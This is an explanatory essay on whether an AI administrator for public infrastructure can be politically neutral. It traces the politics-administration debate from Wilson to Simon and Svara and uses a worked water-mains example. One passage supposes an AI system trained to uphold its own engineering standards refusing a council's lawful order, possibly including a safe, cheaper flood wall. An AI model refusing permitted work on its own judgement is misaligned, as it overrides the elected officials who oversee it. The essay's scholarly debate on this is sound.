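# Can an AI administrator be politically neutral while optimizing public infrastructure?

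## What is neutral administration, and what would an AI administrator do?

Neutral administration is the idea that officials can do the work of government expertly and even-handedly while elected politicians make the political choices. Scholars have debated it since the 1880s, mostly as the politics-administration dichotomy, the doctrine that politicians should decide what government does and officials should only carry it out. An AI administrator is an AI system with authority to make, or in effect settle, decisions about running a public service, within limits that people have set. Public infrastructure seems a natural place to use one because planning bus routes, siting fire stations and replacing pipes all appear to be engineering work rather than political work.

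An imaginary city has money this year to renew the water mains in one of two districts. Renewal costs the same in either district and ends the breaks there. Until a district's mains are renewed, each break leaves the affected homes without water for one day. The engineers agree on all the figures and measure the harm to residents in household-days. A household-day is one household without water for one day.

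| | Hill district | River district |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a year | 12 | 8 |
| Households without water per break | 200 | 400 |
| Household-days without water a year | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Cost of repairs a year | $600,000 | $320,000 |

The hill district's water mains break more often and cost more to patch, while the river district's residents spend more days without water. Which district should get repairs first, and what would make that choice neutral?

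Under one definition of neutrality, called value-freedom, a decision is neutral when it follows from facts alone, with no judgement about what matters more. The water-main decision fails this test even though nobody disputes the figures. Renewing the hill district saves $280,000 more in repairs each year, while renewing the river district spares residents 800 more household-days without water, a difference of $350 per household-day. Whoever starts with the hill district has in effect judged a household's day of running water to be worth less than $350, or more than that if they start with the river district, and inspecting the pipes can't show which judgement is right.

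A non-partisan administrator, by contrast, serves any lawful government equally well and favours no party. The political scientist Hugh Heclo, quoted in a Cato Institute article on government economists, described this as giving one's "best independent judgment" to partisan bosses while staying "sufficiently uncommitted" to do the same for the next ones. If the present council wants lower repair bills, a non-partisan chief engineer plans for the hill district. If the opposition then wins an election on a promise of fewer dry taps, she plans for the river district with as much care.

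Impartiality concerns residents rather than parties. An impartial administrator applies the same publicly stated rule to everyone affected. In *What is Quality of Government?*, Rothstein and Teorell (2005) base this on a division within democracy, in which partisanship is the proper norm for representing people and impartiality is the proper norm for carrying out policies. The 2008 version defines the quality of government as the impartiality of the institutions that exercise its authority. On this view, the council may fight over the rule, but once it adopts one, such as "most household-days first", the water department applies it to every street, including the mayor's.

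An administrator can be neutral in one of these senses and fail in another. An engineer who applies the published rule to every street, and who would apply the opposition's rule just as faithfully, is impartial and non-partisan, but her plan still relies on a value judgment about how much it matters when a household loses water. If each new mayor quietly told her to begin with the streets that voted for him, and she served every mayor equally well, she would favour no party over her career but would not treat households impartially. An official can also be impartial but partisan if he holds all households to the same published rule but stalls when a party he dislikes wins the right to change it.

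### The original case for separation

The first Americans to call for separating politics from administration opposed patronage. Under the spoils system, which grew out of the "rotation in office" of Andrew Jackson's presidency, the winning party gave government jobs to its supporters. Sager and Rosser, in *The politics of the politics-administration dichotomy*, describe civil servants who usually owed their posts to personal ties with politicians and leading industrialists rather than to merit. With the Pendleton Act of 1883, Congress began requiring examinations for federal posts. Four years later Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist and future president, asked what should follow this reform.

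In *The Study of Administration*, Wilson treated fair hiring as "but a prelude to a fuller administrative reform". His best-known sentence is "Administrative questions are not political questions." He argued that politics sets the tasks of administration but should not manipulate the offices that perform them. He took from the jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli the idea that politics deals with what is great and general, and administration with what is small and particular. Assessing and raising a tax is therefore administration, but the law that imposes it stands above administration.

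Wilson also left the official a good deal to decide. He denied that the administrator is "a mere passive instrument" and gave him "a will of his own in the choice of means", drawing the line between "general plans and special means". He even asked for "large powers and unhampered discretion", arguing that the public can praise or blame one powerful official more easily than a crowd of weak ones, and he compared the citizen to a householder who has to trust the cook with the fires and the ovens. This room for choice is usually called administrative discretion, meaning whatever remains open to the person carrying out a policy after applying the law and the instructions. In the imaginary city, a council that votes to renew the whole network over twenty years has made the general plan. The order of the districts, including the $350 judgement, looks like a matter of means and falls to the engineer.

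In return he asked officials to be non-partisan and loyal to whoever governs. He defined good behaviour as "steady, hearty allegiance to the policy of the government they serve", and wanted public opinion to act as an "authoritative critic" without interfering in daily details. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, a study of how the doctrine developed, finds a tension in the reformers' programme. They had to separate administration from politicians to make it businesslike, but also subordinate it to them to make it responsible. A city that hands its mains to an AI system faces the same problem. If councillors can reorder the list whenever a constituent calls, they bring back the interference the reformers wanted to end, but if they cannot change the list at all, nobody the voters can remove is accountable for it.

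Frank Goodnow, who taught administrative law at Columbia University, made the distinction more exact. *Politics and Administration* (Goodnow, 1900) argues that every government has to express the will of the state and then execute it. Goodnow called the first function politics and the second administration, but he warned against matching each function to one institution. Legislatures mainly express the state's will, but they keep some control over its execution. Executive bodies mainly execute it, but governments "often, and indeed usually" entrust them with expressing that will in its details, provided the details conform to the principles the legislature has laid down. By this account, a water department that decides the order of the districts is legitimately doing a small piece of politics.

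Goodnow also considered the alternative, in which the legislature prescribes both what officers do and how they do it, leaving them almost no discretion. He thought no real government could run on a pure version of this system. "Anarchy would be the result of any such attempt", he wrote, because no legislature has ever been able to exercise the control it requires. The American states had come fairly near to it, with officers who were bound by detailed statutes and answered to the courts instead of to a superior. Someone still had to co-ordinate the people who made the law with those who carried it out, and party organisations did this by choosing both. The attempt to leave officials nothing to decide had therefore helped to bring parties into administration, which is a reason for caution about trying to make a machine neutral by writing out its instructions in full.

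Sager and Rosser write that Wilson and Goodnow wanted to separate politics from administration to protect administration, whereas the German sociologist Max Weber wanted to protect politics. Writing around the end of the First World War, when German political leadership was weak and the bureaucracy strong, Weber feared *Beamtenherrschaft*, rule by officials. Overeem draws Weber's view largely from two political writings of 1918 and 1919. On this view, a politician's job is to fight, while officials should administer *sine ira et studio*, without anger or partiality. Officials' honour lies in objecting to an order they think mistaken, then carrying it out as well as possible if their superior insists. Weber thought a politician who behaved this way would deserve contempt, because politicians have to take personal responsibility for a cause.

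Weber therefore based the difference on the kind of responsibility each bears. He did not think the subject of a decision could settle who should make it, because any question, "no matter how technical", can become politically relevant. If the hill district is rich and the river district poor, the engineers' list may well decide the next election, even if it is called technical. Of the classical arguments, this one poses the most difficulty for a plan to confine AI to technical work, because it implies that nobody can permanently define in advance which subjects are technical.

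The phrase "neutral competence" came later, from the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman. He defined it in 1956, in a passage Overeem quotes, as the ability to do the work of government expertly and by "explicit, objective standards", without regard to personal, party or other loyalties. Overeem points out that the phrase combines staying out of politics with having professional skill, and a person can do either without the other. Kaufman described neutral competence as one of three values that American institutions had pursued in succession, alongside representativeness and executive leadership. His definition covers non-partisanship and comes close to impartiality, but it doesn't specify who writes the standards. "Most household-days first" and "highest repair bill first" are both explicit standards that an engineer can apply objectively.

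The doctrine's wording had also changed by Kaufman's time. From the 1930s, writers on administration replaced Wilson and Goodnow's "politics" with "policy", a shift that Overeem traces to an essay Luther Gulick published in 1933. This turned a demand to keep party bosses out of the water department into a claim that the water department makes no policy. Critics later refuted this cruder claim, which neither Wilson nor Goodnow had held. Some historians of the field, including James Svara, deny that the two men believed in a dichotomy at all. Overeem replies that both wanted a real separation in practice, not merely a distinction on paper, and Wilson's own writing seems to support him. The dispute does not affect the most important point here, that Wilson, Goodnow and Weber all expected officials to exercise judgement and none of them claimed that value-freedom made administration neutral.

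### Three kinds of system

What an AI system would do in the engineer's place depends heavily on the type of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) criticizes research on government for often treating AI as a single category and drawing conclusions broader than the system under study can support. It proposes that researchers distinguish two systems whenever they have different implications for public values such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. It sorts systems into five classes, called hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. For infrastructure, a rougher division into optimizers, predictive models and language-model agents is enough to begin with.

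An optimizer solves a problem that somebody has already stated. The statement has two parts. One is the objective function, the single quantity that the optimizer must make as large or as small as possible. The other is a set of constraints, the conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Suppose the city now has *n* stretches of main to consider. Let *x*ᵢ equal 1 if the plan renews stretch *i* and 0 if it does not, let *b*ᵢ be the household-days that renewal would save, let *c*ᵢ be its cost, and let *B* be the budget. The problem is then to

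maximise *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ, subject to *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The software searches the possible combinations and returns the best list it can find. In the two-district city, it returns the river district. If *b*ᵢ stands for savings on repairs instead, the same program returns the hill district.

Because a person writes the objective, this kind of optimizer is closest to the hand-coded class, in which people write the decision rules rather than having the machine learn them from data. Auditors can read such rules, which helps with impartiality but does not guarantee equal effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. Everyone can read the rule, and it applies to all applicants alike, but it may still discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave.

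Optimizers can hold direct authority. SCOOT, a British signal-control system that traffic engineers have used for decades, makes small, frequent changes to the timing of traffic lights to cut delays and stops. Engineers set the limits beforehand, and officials don't approve individual changes.

A predictive model does a narrower job. It estimates, for example, the probability *p*ᵢ that stretch *i* will break next year, based on the pipe's age and material, the surrounding soil and its record of past breaks. It does not recommend which pipes to renew. To set priorities, someone has to multiply the probability by the consequences of a break, which include household-days, dollars, flooded basements and closed schools, so someone must again decide what each is worth. Water utilities have long used such forecasts to help rank pipes, typically as advice to the engineers who draw up the renewal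 programme. The model has no formal authority, but it gains some in practice when a department simply renews the pipes ranked highest, and if nobody ever overrules the ranking, it in effect determines which pipes are renewed.

The third kind starts from looser instructions. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and responds to instructions in ordinary language. It can act as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with other software. A council could tell such an agent only to keep the water running at reasonable cost and treat the districts fairly. Before planning, the agent has to turn "reasonable" and "fairly" into quantities. It might choose household-days, dollars, or some blend of the two as the objective, then obtain the forecasts, run an optimizer and draft the work orders. With the first two kinds, a person had to write the optimizer's objective or weigh the predictive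 model's forecast. The agent can do both, so it has most of the discretion that Wilson gave to the human official.

The agent's permissions determine how much authority comes with that discretion. An agent that can only read files and draft a plan is an adviser, though a busy department may approve its drafts without reading them. An agent that can issue work orders and pay contractors is a full administrator. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, which suggests that governments may be willing to grant AI more than a drafting role.

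### Ends for people, means for the machine

These systems make it possible to revive Wilson's division between general plans and special means in a stricter form, with people deciding the ends and an AI confined to technical work finding the means. In the city with the old mains, councillors would debate and vote on the objective function, the budget and perhaps a minimum standard of service for every district. The AI administrator would compute the list of streets from these decisions and publish it with the rule that produced it.

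An AI administrator has attractions that the reformers of the 1880s would have recognised. It has no relatives to hire. It can apply one published rule to a hundred thousand pipes, and when control of the council changes, the new majority can amend the objective and have a new plan the same day. Few human departments have been as impartial and non-partisan as such a system would be if it worked as intended.

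Value-freedom is harder to achieve this way, because the AI administrator's work is free of value judgements only if the council has already made all of them in its instructions. Goodnow doubted that any legislature could direct human officers so completely. A council that votes for "the fewest household-days without water" has at least answered the question that divided the two districts. If it votes to "replace the worst mains first", the AI administrator still has to decide what "worst" means, and on the figures above the crews would go to the hill district under one reading and to the river under another.

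## Why did critics say administrators cannot avoid political choices?

A council that votes to "replace the worst mains first" leaves its engineer to decide which mains are worst, and American scholars of the 1940s came to think that every mandate leaves administrators such choices. They quickly gave up the politics-administration dichotomy. Overeem dates the first doubts to the 1930s and the open repudiation to the 1940s, following Dwight Waldo, a political theorist and one of the dichotomy's chief critics. Waldo later wrote that by the 1950s people commonly called it "an outworn if not ludicrous creed". The war was part of the reason. Many teachers of the subject took government posts during it, and Dubnick (2018), in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*, describes a postwar group of "realists" who were ready to question their earlier beliefs.

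Critics made three arguments that are easily confused, about incomplete instructions, the meaning of efficiency, and the information politicians receive from their officials. Even if one of these arguments did not apply to an administrator, the others still might.

### Incomplete instructions

Paul Appleby, a former senior official in the Department of Agriculture, argued in *Policy and Administration* (1949) that whether a question counts as policy depends on where one stands in the hierarchy. People at any level see what they or their superiors decide as policy, and "everything that may be left to a lower level is 'administration'". For example, a council sees the order in which streets get new asphalt as administration, but the foreman who receives the list sees it as policy and thinks of what he leaves to his crew, such as which end of the street to dig up first, as administration. An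 outside observer sees both policy and administration at every level. Controversy moves a question upward, so if shopkeepers complain that the roadworks will ruin their Christmas trade, the choice of which end to start from may reach the mayor.

James Svara, a political scientist who studied local government in North Carolina, observed in the journal Popular Government (1986) that staff largely determine the formulas by which cities distribute services, including which streets get paved. He classed these formulas as policy because they determine the amount and quality of service particular citizens receive. He also thought a council would be overwhelmed if it tried to make all policy itself. A formula can rank streets by surface condition, traffic or number of complaints. Each ranking would send paving crews to different neighbourhoods, and each is consistent with an instruction to keep the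 streets in good repair.

Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, applied the argument to individual cases in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He defined an official as having discretion whenever the effective limits on her power leave her free to choose between courses of action, or between acting and doing nothing. Suppose a statute requires a water department to disconnect any household three months behind on its bill. If nobody checks, and the clerk can set a file aside, she has discretion despite the statute. The households she spares will not appeal, so a court is unlikely to review her decision.

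Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that administrators make political choices more because of their working conditions than because of how laws are worded. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more demand than they have time for, so they ration their help. They make people wait, simplify cases and favour those who are easiest to help, and these routines become the policy that the public experiences. Lipsky wrote about officials who deal with people face to face, but a water department's dispatcher with forty reported leaks and five crews is in much the same position. If she sends the crews to whoever rings back most often, the city has a policy of favouring persistent callers, even though no councillor voted for it.

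Davis himself supplied much of the best reply. He wanted officials to keep their discretion but narrow it by publishing their own rules, to give reasons for their decisions, and to have someone else check the results. The dispatcher could announce that hospitals come first, followed by the leaks that cut off the most homes. Her ranking would still be policy, but councillors could see it and overrule it. Overeem adds that officials do not take over the legislators' role when they fill gaps that legislators left in a law, perhaps deliberately. Both replies answer the charge that discretion is uncontrolled, but neither makes administration value-free, because whoever writes the ranking decides whose leak matters more.

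### Efficient for what purpose?

Many writers on administration before the Second World War hoped that efficiency alone could guide officials where their instructions ran out. In *The Administrative State* (1948), Dwight Waldo argued that efficiency could not stand alone as a value. In his example, a rifle is more efficient than a bag of meal for killing a bear, but less efficient for keeping one alive. An efficient method achieves more of some goal for a given effort, and someone still has to choose the goal.

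A city with $1 million for resurfacing has the same difficulty. It can resurface ten miles of residential street, which cost $100,000 a mile and carry 500 vehicles a day, or four miles of main road, which cost $250,000 a mile and carry 15,000. The residential plan is two and a half times as efficient if the city wants to renew as many miles of road as possible. But if it wants to give drivers a smooth surface, the main-road plan is twelve times as efficient, because it provides 60,000 vehicle-miles a day on new asphalt, compared with 5,000 for the residential plan. An engineer who promises only to spend the money efficiently has therefore not settled which streets to resurface, since that depends on the purpose.

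Some savings, however, are worth making whatever one thinks roads are for. If two crews could do all their present work with a quarter less fuel by swapping depots, a council could approve the swap without settling that question. Waldo seems to have allowed for such cases, since he wrote that policy reaches into administration at every level, except perhaps for "the completely mechanical operations". He did not establish how much public work is like the depot swap and how much is like the resurfacing, and the balance probably varies by department. Once a department has made the easy savings, though, doing more for one purpose usually means doing less for another.

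### Who chooses the options?

Even a council with settled views about roads and taxes depends on its officials for the facts. Max Weber insisted that officials obey, but he also thought that a politician facing a trained official was like an amateur facing an expert. Waldo was more hopeful about this imbalance and wanted administrators to contribute to policy what they knew and citizens and politicians did not. But officials who can use their knowledge to improve a decision can also use it to steer the decision toward the outcome they prefer.

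A chief engineer might bring a council two proposals for a failing bridge, to replace it for $40 million or to close it. She does not mention that $9 million of repairs would keep it open to cars, though not to lorries, for another fifteen years, because she considers this poor engineering. After an open debate the council votes to replace the bridge, but she has already ruled out an option that some councillors might have preferred.

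Some council members have accused their city managers of steering them with incomplete or slanted information, and of offering only the options the manager preferred. Svara reported these complaints in Popular Government after interviewing mayors, managers, council members, department heads and community leaders in five large North Carolina cities in 1982 and 1983. The interviews are weak evidence of how often this happens, because he didn't say how many council members complained, and council members who lose an argument have a motive to blame the briefing.

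As a remedy, Svara proposed that managers have a professional duty to give complete and unbiased information, present their own recommendation alongside the full range of alternatives, and explain what each would do. Shutting officials out of the discussion would probably make policy worse. Schuh (2023), a retired federal official who still defends a degree of separation, thinks that politicians who ignore technical limits produce failures. Her example is a wall on the Mexican border, which people can tunnel under, climb over or saw through. She wants politicians and administrators to inform each other while the elected official keeps the right to decide.

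Selden, Brewer and Brudney (1999) concluded in *The Role of City Managers* that councils appear able to control their managers, but that most prefer to trust them and share the work. *City Managers' Policy Leadership in Council-Manager Cities*, a study of Florida cities, found that a council's willingness to let its manager influence policy varied with the mayor's political experience, the manager's professionalism, and how closely the manager's preferences matched the council's. These findings suggest that councils give their managers considerable influence and could presumably take it back. But they would first have to notice a reason to do so, and the councillors who voted on the bridge had none.

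### Simon's repair

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later helped found research on artificial intelligence, accepted much of the criticism and looked for a version of the dichotomy that could withstand it. His *Administrative Behavior* (1947) began as a dissertation at the University of Chicago, where, according to Dubnick, he attended Rudolf Carnap's logic courses. Carnap was a prominent member of the Vienna Circle, the philosophers behind logical positivism. They held that scientific statements must be verifiable by observation, which statements about what ought to be done are not.

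Simon complained that Goodnow had come "perilously close" to equating policy with deciding and administration with doing, although administrators plainly make decisions too. He proposed instead to divide the premises of each decision into factual and value premises. A factual premise describes the world, and evidence can show it to be true or false. A value premise states what to aim at, and no observation can prove it. Every decision needs both. For example, facts about pipes alone don't imply that crews should start in the river district, but they may imply it when combined with a ranking of aims.

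The city with two districts of old mains shows how this works. Let *v* be the value, in dollars, that the city places on one household-day of running water. Renewing a district is then worth the repairs it saves plus *v* times the household-days it spares:

hill district: 600,000 + 2,400*v*

river district: 320,000 + 3,200*v*

The repair costs and the household-days are factual premises, and *v* is a value premise. If the council sets *v* at $200, renewal is worth $1,080,000 a year in the hill district and $960,000 in the river district, so an engineer who starts with the river district has made a mistake. If the council sets *v* at $500, renewal is worth $1,800,000 in the hill district and $1,920,000 in the river district, and the same engineer is right. Simon thought a decision could be correct only relative to its aims.

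Simon then divided the work between institutions. Evidence cannot settle value premises, so democratic procedures have to, while experts can be trusted with many of the factual premises. Because real questions mix the two, he suggested sending each question to the legislature or to officials according to how large a part values played in it and how far people disputed the facts. He wanted officials to answer for any value judgements they still had to make. Simon could also grant Waldo's point that efficiency, as a rule for getting the most of whatever somebody else has chosen, is empty until they choose. For Simon, that emptiness made the rule suitable for a neutral administrator.

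This position is the closest of the classical ones to the proposal that councils should set the ends and an AI administrator find the means. When an optimizer picks which stretches of main to renew, the decision to count household-days is a value premise, the figures for each stretch are factual premises, and the software deduces the choice from them. An optimizer has an advantage over Simon's human officials because it cannot run until someone has entered an objective, whereas an engineer may use a private figure for *v* throughout her career without stating it.

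In a footnote to *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration*, Waldo (1952) rejected Simon's separation of factual decisions from values, denying that there was any "realm of 'factual decisions' from which values are excluded". He argued that deciding means picking one option over another, and "to choose between alternatives is to introduce values". He admitted that the weight of authority was against him. He praised Simon's contributions, but only those made when Simon had "worked free of the methodology he has asserted".

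The same journal then printed replies by Simon, Drucker and Waldo (1952). Simon answered that he had never claimed any decision was purely factual, only that factual premises could be distinguished from value premises. Waldo now understood the positivists to hold that all decisions rest partly on unproved value premises. He objected that this let them admit that values were everywhere while refusing "to deal with them as values". When asked about a value, he wrote, the positivist "points to an escalator that ascends and ascends but never arrives anywhere". In the water department, the engineer would justify $500 by citing the council's vote, and the council would justify its vote by citing its legal authority. Waldo wanted to know what made that authority legitimate.

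Simon's argument was logically stronger. Waldo's footnote attacked a claim about whole decisions, while Simon was distinguishing the factual and value premises within them. Waldo later compared fact and value to body and soul, distinct in essence but joined in life, which mocks the distinction without refuting it. But Simon's defence limits what can be delegated. If every decision contains a value premise, no decision is purely technical, and a council can hand over to experts or a machine only the reasoning that remains after somebody has supplied all the values. Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, later doubted that people could meet this demanding condition, since they often choose their values and policies together.

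Waldo was also right to worry about what happens to values once analysts set them aside. *Are proverbs really so bad?*, an article on Simon's influence, reports the complaint that logical positivism led the discipline to ignore value-laden questions that matter to government. Dubnick concludes that both men won. Simon's approach led to a separate administrative science, and he received a Nobel prize, while Waldo kept the loyalty of most public administration scholars.

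### Conscience or outside control

If officials will have discretion whatever the doctrine, someone has to decide how to restrain it. The political scientists Carl Friedrich of Harvard and Herman Finer, who came from Britain, had already debated this in 1940 and 1941. Friedrich thought modern policy was too technical, and changed too fast, for legislators to direct it by command. He argued that responsible officials therefore had to answer to the standards of their profession and to public feeling, and that colleagues who understood the work could best judge them. Finer thought this relied on officials' good intentions. He believed responsibility meant answering to elected representatives, who should direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible and be able to punish them. He feared that officials who answered mainly to their own consciences would eventually override the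 public for its own good.

A council might order an engineer to build the cheapest available flood wall, which she believes will fail in a once-in-fifty-years storm. Friedrich's position would support her in resisting, perhaps to the point of refusing to sign the plans, though this lets engineers veto a lawful budget by citing their own standards. Finer's would have her warn the council and then build what it ordered, even though people may drown, because the councillors have to face the voters and she does not. Both men accepted that administrators like her have choices to make, but they disagreed about how far policy and its execution overlap. Friedrich allowed that there was "probably more politics in the formation of policy" and more administration in carrying it out, which Finer called "a delicious understatement".

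Critics also used Nazi Germany to argue that officials must act on conscience. In 1952 the political scientist Norton Long was glad that American officials, unlike German ones, were not a neutral tool "available to Nazi and democrat alike". His objection is to non-partisanship itself, at least when it has no moral limit. Overeem doubts this account of Nazi Germany. He thinks the Nazi state kept officials subordinate to politicians but violated the separation between them, and that blaming an institutional arrangement obscures the immorality of the people who served in it. He still takes the danger seriously, and wants officials to follow professional and moral norms as well as the law.

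Designers of an AI administrator would have to choose between Friedrich's and Finer's approaches in advance. They could train the system to uphold engineering safety standards, or they could make it do whatever the council orders and rely on people to inspect and overrule it. A system with standards that let it refuse the flood wall might also refuse a safe wall that was cheaper than the one it would have chosen.

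### What city managers do

The early critics argued mostly from anecdote and their own experience of government. Systematic studies came from the 1970s onward. Svara's are especially relevant because he studied council-manager government, in which an elected council hires a professional to run the city. This resembles the proposed relationship between a council and an AI administrator.

Svara concluded from his interviews that the split between policy and administration was too coarse, and he replaced it with four dimensions. Mission covers a city's purpose and scope, such as whether it should take over a private bus service. Policy covers budgets, land-use plans and particular programmes. Administration covers completing projects and delivering services, and management covers controlling staff, money and purchasing. In the cities he visited, the council was mainly responsible for mission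 and the manager for management, and they shared policy and administration.

In 1987 he tested this with a postal survey of 216 city managers and 94 county managers in North Carolina, which he reported in Popular Government in 1989. Replies came from 131 city managers and 58 county managers, just over 60 per cent of each group. Managers rated their own involvement in specific decisions from 1 (not involved) to 5 (handling the matter entirely), with 3 meaning advising or reviewing and 4 meaning leading or guiding. They also rated the involvement of their governing boards. The last column below gives the association between the two sets of ratings, on a measure from −1 to +1.

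| Dimension | City managers' average | County managers' average | City managers rated high or very high | Association with the board's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | 3.6 | 3.6 | More than half | +0.13 |
| Policy | 3.8 | 3.8 | 73% | −0.30 |
| Administration | 3.9 | 3.8 | About three quarters | −0.16 |
| Management | 4.1 | 4.0 | About four fifths | −0.62 |

The average manager came closer to leading on policy than to advising on it. If managers only carried out what councils decided, the ratings for mission and policy would be near the bottom of the scale. Managers were more involved than their boards in everything except changing governmental institutions, adding or dropping programmes, and reviewing and approving the budget. They rated their part in drafting the budget at 4.3.

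The last column bears on whether active managers crowd out elected politicians. They seem to in management, though boards that stay out of management may instead leave managers more room, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. The tendency is weaker in policy and was not statistically significant in administration. In mission, the relationship is slightly positive, so boards with active managers were, if anything, more active in setting the city's direction. Svara took this as evidence that strong managers can complement strong councils. He may be right, but the managers supplied both sets of ratings, and a manager who leads on policy has some reason to describe the council as active.

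Every manager agreed that a manager should actively promote equity and fairness in the distribution of existing services, which is a commitment about who gets what. Yet more than half, including 86 per cent of the oldest managers, also said they would rather act as administrators and leave policy to the council. Svara attributed this to ambivalence about their newer roles.

The idea that managers stay out of policy has persisted. In an article from ICMA, the city managers' professional association, the writer recalls an experienced manager telling newcomers that he never gives his council policy advice, although the profession has expected managers to take part in policy from the start. *Political and Administrative Roles in City Government*, a study of economic development, found that managers were centrally involved in shaping goals as well as carrying them out. The Rose Institute's *2025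 California City Managers Survey* also notes that councils are expected to set policy but that managers often help form it.

### Shaping policy without serving a party

Overeem accepts nearly all of this evidence but rejects the usual conclusion from it. In his summary, critics reason that officials have discretion and therefore shape policy, that shaping policy means taking part in politics, and that the dichotomy therefore fails. He thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly. Discretion presupposes limits, and he borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of it to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. In modern governments, politicians typically set these limits. Shaping policy is also not politics in every sense of the word. A manager who drafts a budget has not campaigned for anyone or used the money to reward a party's supporters.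 In Overeem's view, politics and administration overlap in policy-making, but this makes them no more identical "than twilight makes day and night".

City managers make a similar distinction in their own rules. Under the ICMA code of ethics, which Svara reprinted in 1986, managers submit policy proposals to elected officials but may not take part in the election of the council that employs them, or in partisan activity that would impair their work. Appleby, who did more than most to discredit the old doctrine, called everything a government does political. But he thought that "only a small part of politics is partisan", and he wanted administrators to stay out of that part.

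Svara rejected the compromise, arguing that it was "not conceptually possible" to have a dichotomy that keeps politicians out of administration but lets administrators into policy. Overeem answers that Svara insists on the strictest definition, under which administrators have no part in shaping policy and presumably exercise no discretion. Overeem seems right on this point, since thousands of managers draft budgets and stay out of elections without contradiction. But his defence depends on limiting "politics" to something like the contest for power. In that sense, choosing between the hill district and the river district is not politics, however much the residents care about the result. Most of the critics meant something broader, closer to deciding who gets what. Distinguishing the two meanings resolves much of the disagreement.

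Overeem also argues that no survey could refute the dichotomy, because it is a norm, and a norm can be sound even when people break it. This is a fair defence of a standard for human officials, but it helps less when a city buys an AI administrator because the vendor says it will be neutral. The vendor is predicting how the system will behave, and evidence of its behaviour can prove that prediction wrong.

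Studies of human officials show that discretion is pervasive, and that among city managers it extends to the goals of government as well as the means. It is less certain how much of an ordinary official's day involves discretion because, as Overeem points out, researchers have tended to study the "contested territory" where politicians and officials meet. The studies also don't show that officials use their discretion to favor a party. Svara's survey measured how involved managers were, but not which party gained from their involvement. To establish partisanship, a researcher would need to show, for example, that a paving formula shifted towards districts that voted for the manager's side, or that managers worked harder for one majority than for the next.

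Officials can also favor some groups over others without favoring a party. Svara cites a 1979 survey by Elizabeth Howe and Jerome Kaufman, in which American planners judged the ethics of actions such as releasing reports or leaking information. Planners were more likely to consider these actions unethical when they helped developers, business groups or white homeowners than when they helped environmental or low-income groups. A planner with this double standard could serve Democratic and Republican councils with equal loyalty, but might still respond differently to a developer and a tenants' group who each asked for the unpublished file on a new road.

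## Does automation remove discretion or move it?

A planner who releases an unpublished file to a tenants' group but refuses it to a developer is using her discretion to help one side. A program that releases every planning file after thirty days would treat both alike, and it has no personal or political interests. But someone still has to use discretion to choose the thirty days and to decide whether an engineer's rough notes count as part of the file.

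### From officials to system designers

The best-known study of this problem is Dutch. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, examined large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They describe three stages of automation:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Support the official | Lead the process | Decide the case |
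| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Room the law leaves to officials | Ample | Little | None |

Student grants went through all three. At first, officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

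The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. The agency needed standard categories to print standard decisions, and it needed the same information about every student to sort them into those categories. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, after which clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. From about 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks too, because students could enter their own data and the system could fetch incomes from the tax authority.

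Until 1990, a police officer in the Netherlands could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. The country then moved speeding offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central computer system to handle them. Cameras photographed number plates, the system sent out fixed fines, and a prosecutor looked at a case only if the driver appealed. Under the old system, a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could get the fine reduced, but the new law did not allow this.

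Automation removed some discretion, since nobody at the grants agency could now reduce a girl's money because of her sewing. But the designers had to turn the law into code, and the law did not define all its terms. Bovens and Zouridis report that an administrative court later rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. That interpretation applied to every student in the system, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only the students on her list.

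Linking two systems can make policy too. If the grants agency takes its income figures from the tax authority, it is efficient for both to define income the same way, but changing the definition can change who gets a grant. Designers therefore help to write the general rules, which is closer to legislating than to deciding a case, so Bovens and Zouridis see their power mainly as a problem of political control. Dutch politicians had approved the new laws and the spending on computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted the change.

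The study covers only two agencies and only decisions that fit a legal formula, so its findings may not apply everywhere. It predicted that automation would go furthest where the law takes an if/then form, and less far where the law lists interests for an official to weigh. Infrastructure departments work under both kinds of rule. A water department's billing code is mostly if/then, while an instruction to place bus stops for "convenience and safety" requires someone to weigh the two. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later saw the same shift of discretion from case managers to programmers and data analysts, increasingly in permit decisions as well.

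More recent work finds that people other than a system's designers also hold discretion. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution. Drawing on other researchers' case studies, they describe how software in Valencia's regional government flags financial irregularities in public purchasing and civil servants interpret the alerts. In two Swedish municipalities, software proposes decisions on social assistance, and caseworkers keep the final say where a case needs judgement. In Brazil's environmental military police, power moved up to commanders, who could follow officers on dashboards once the officers began working from screens and GPS data.

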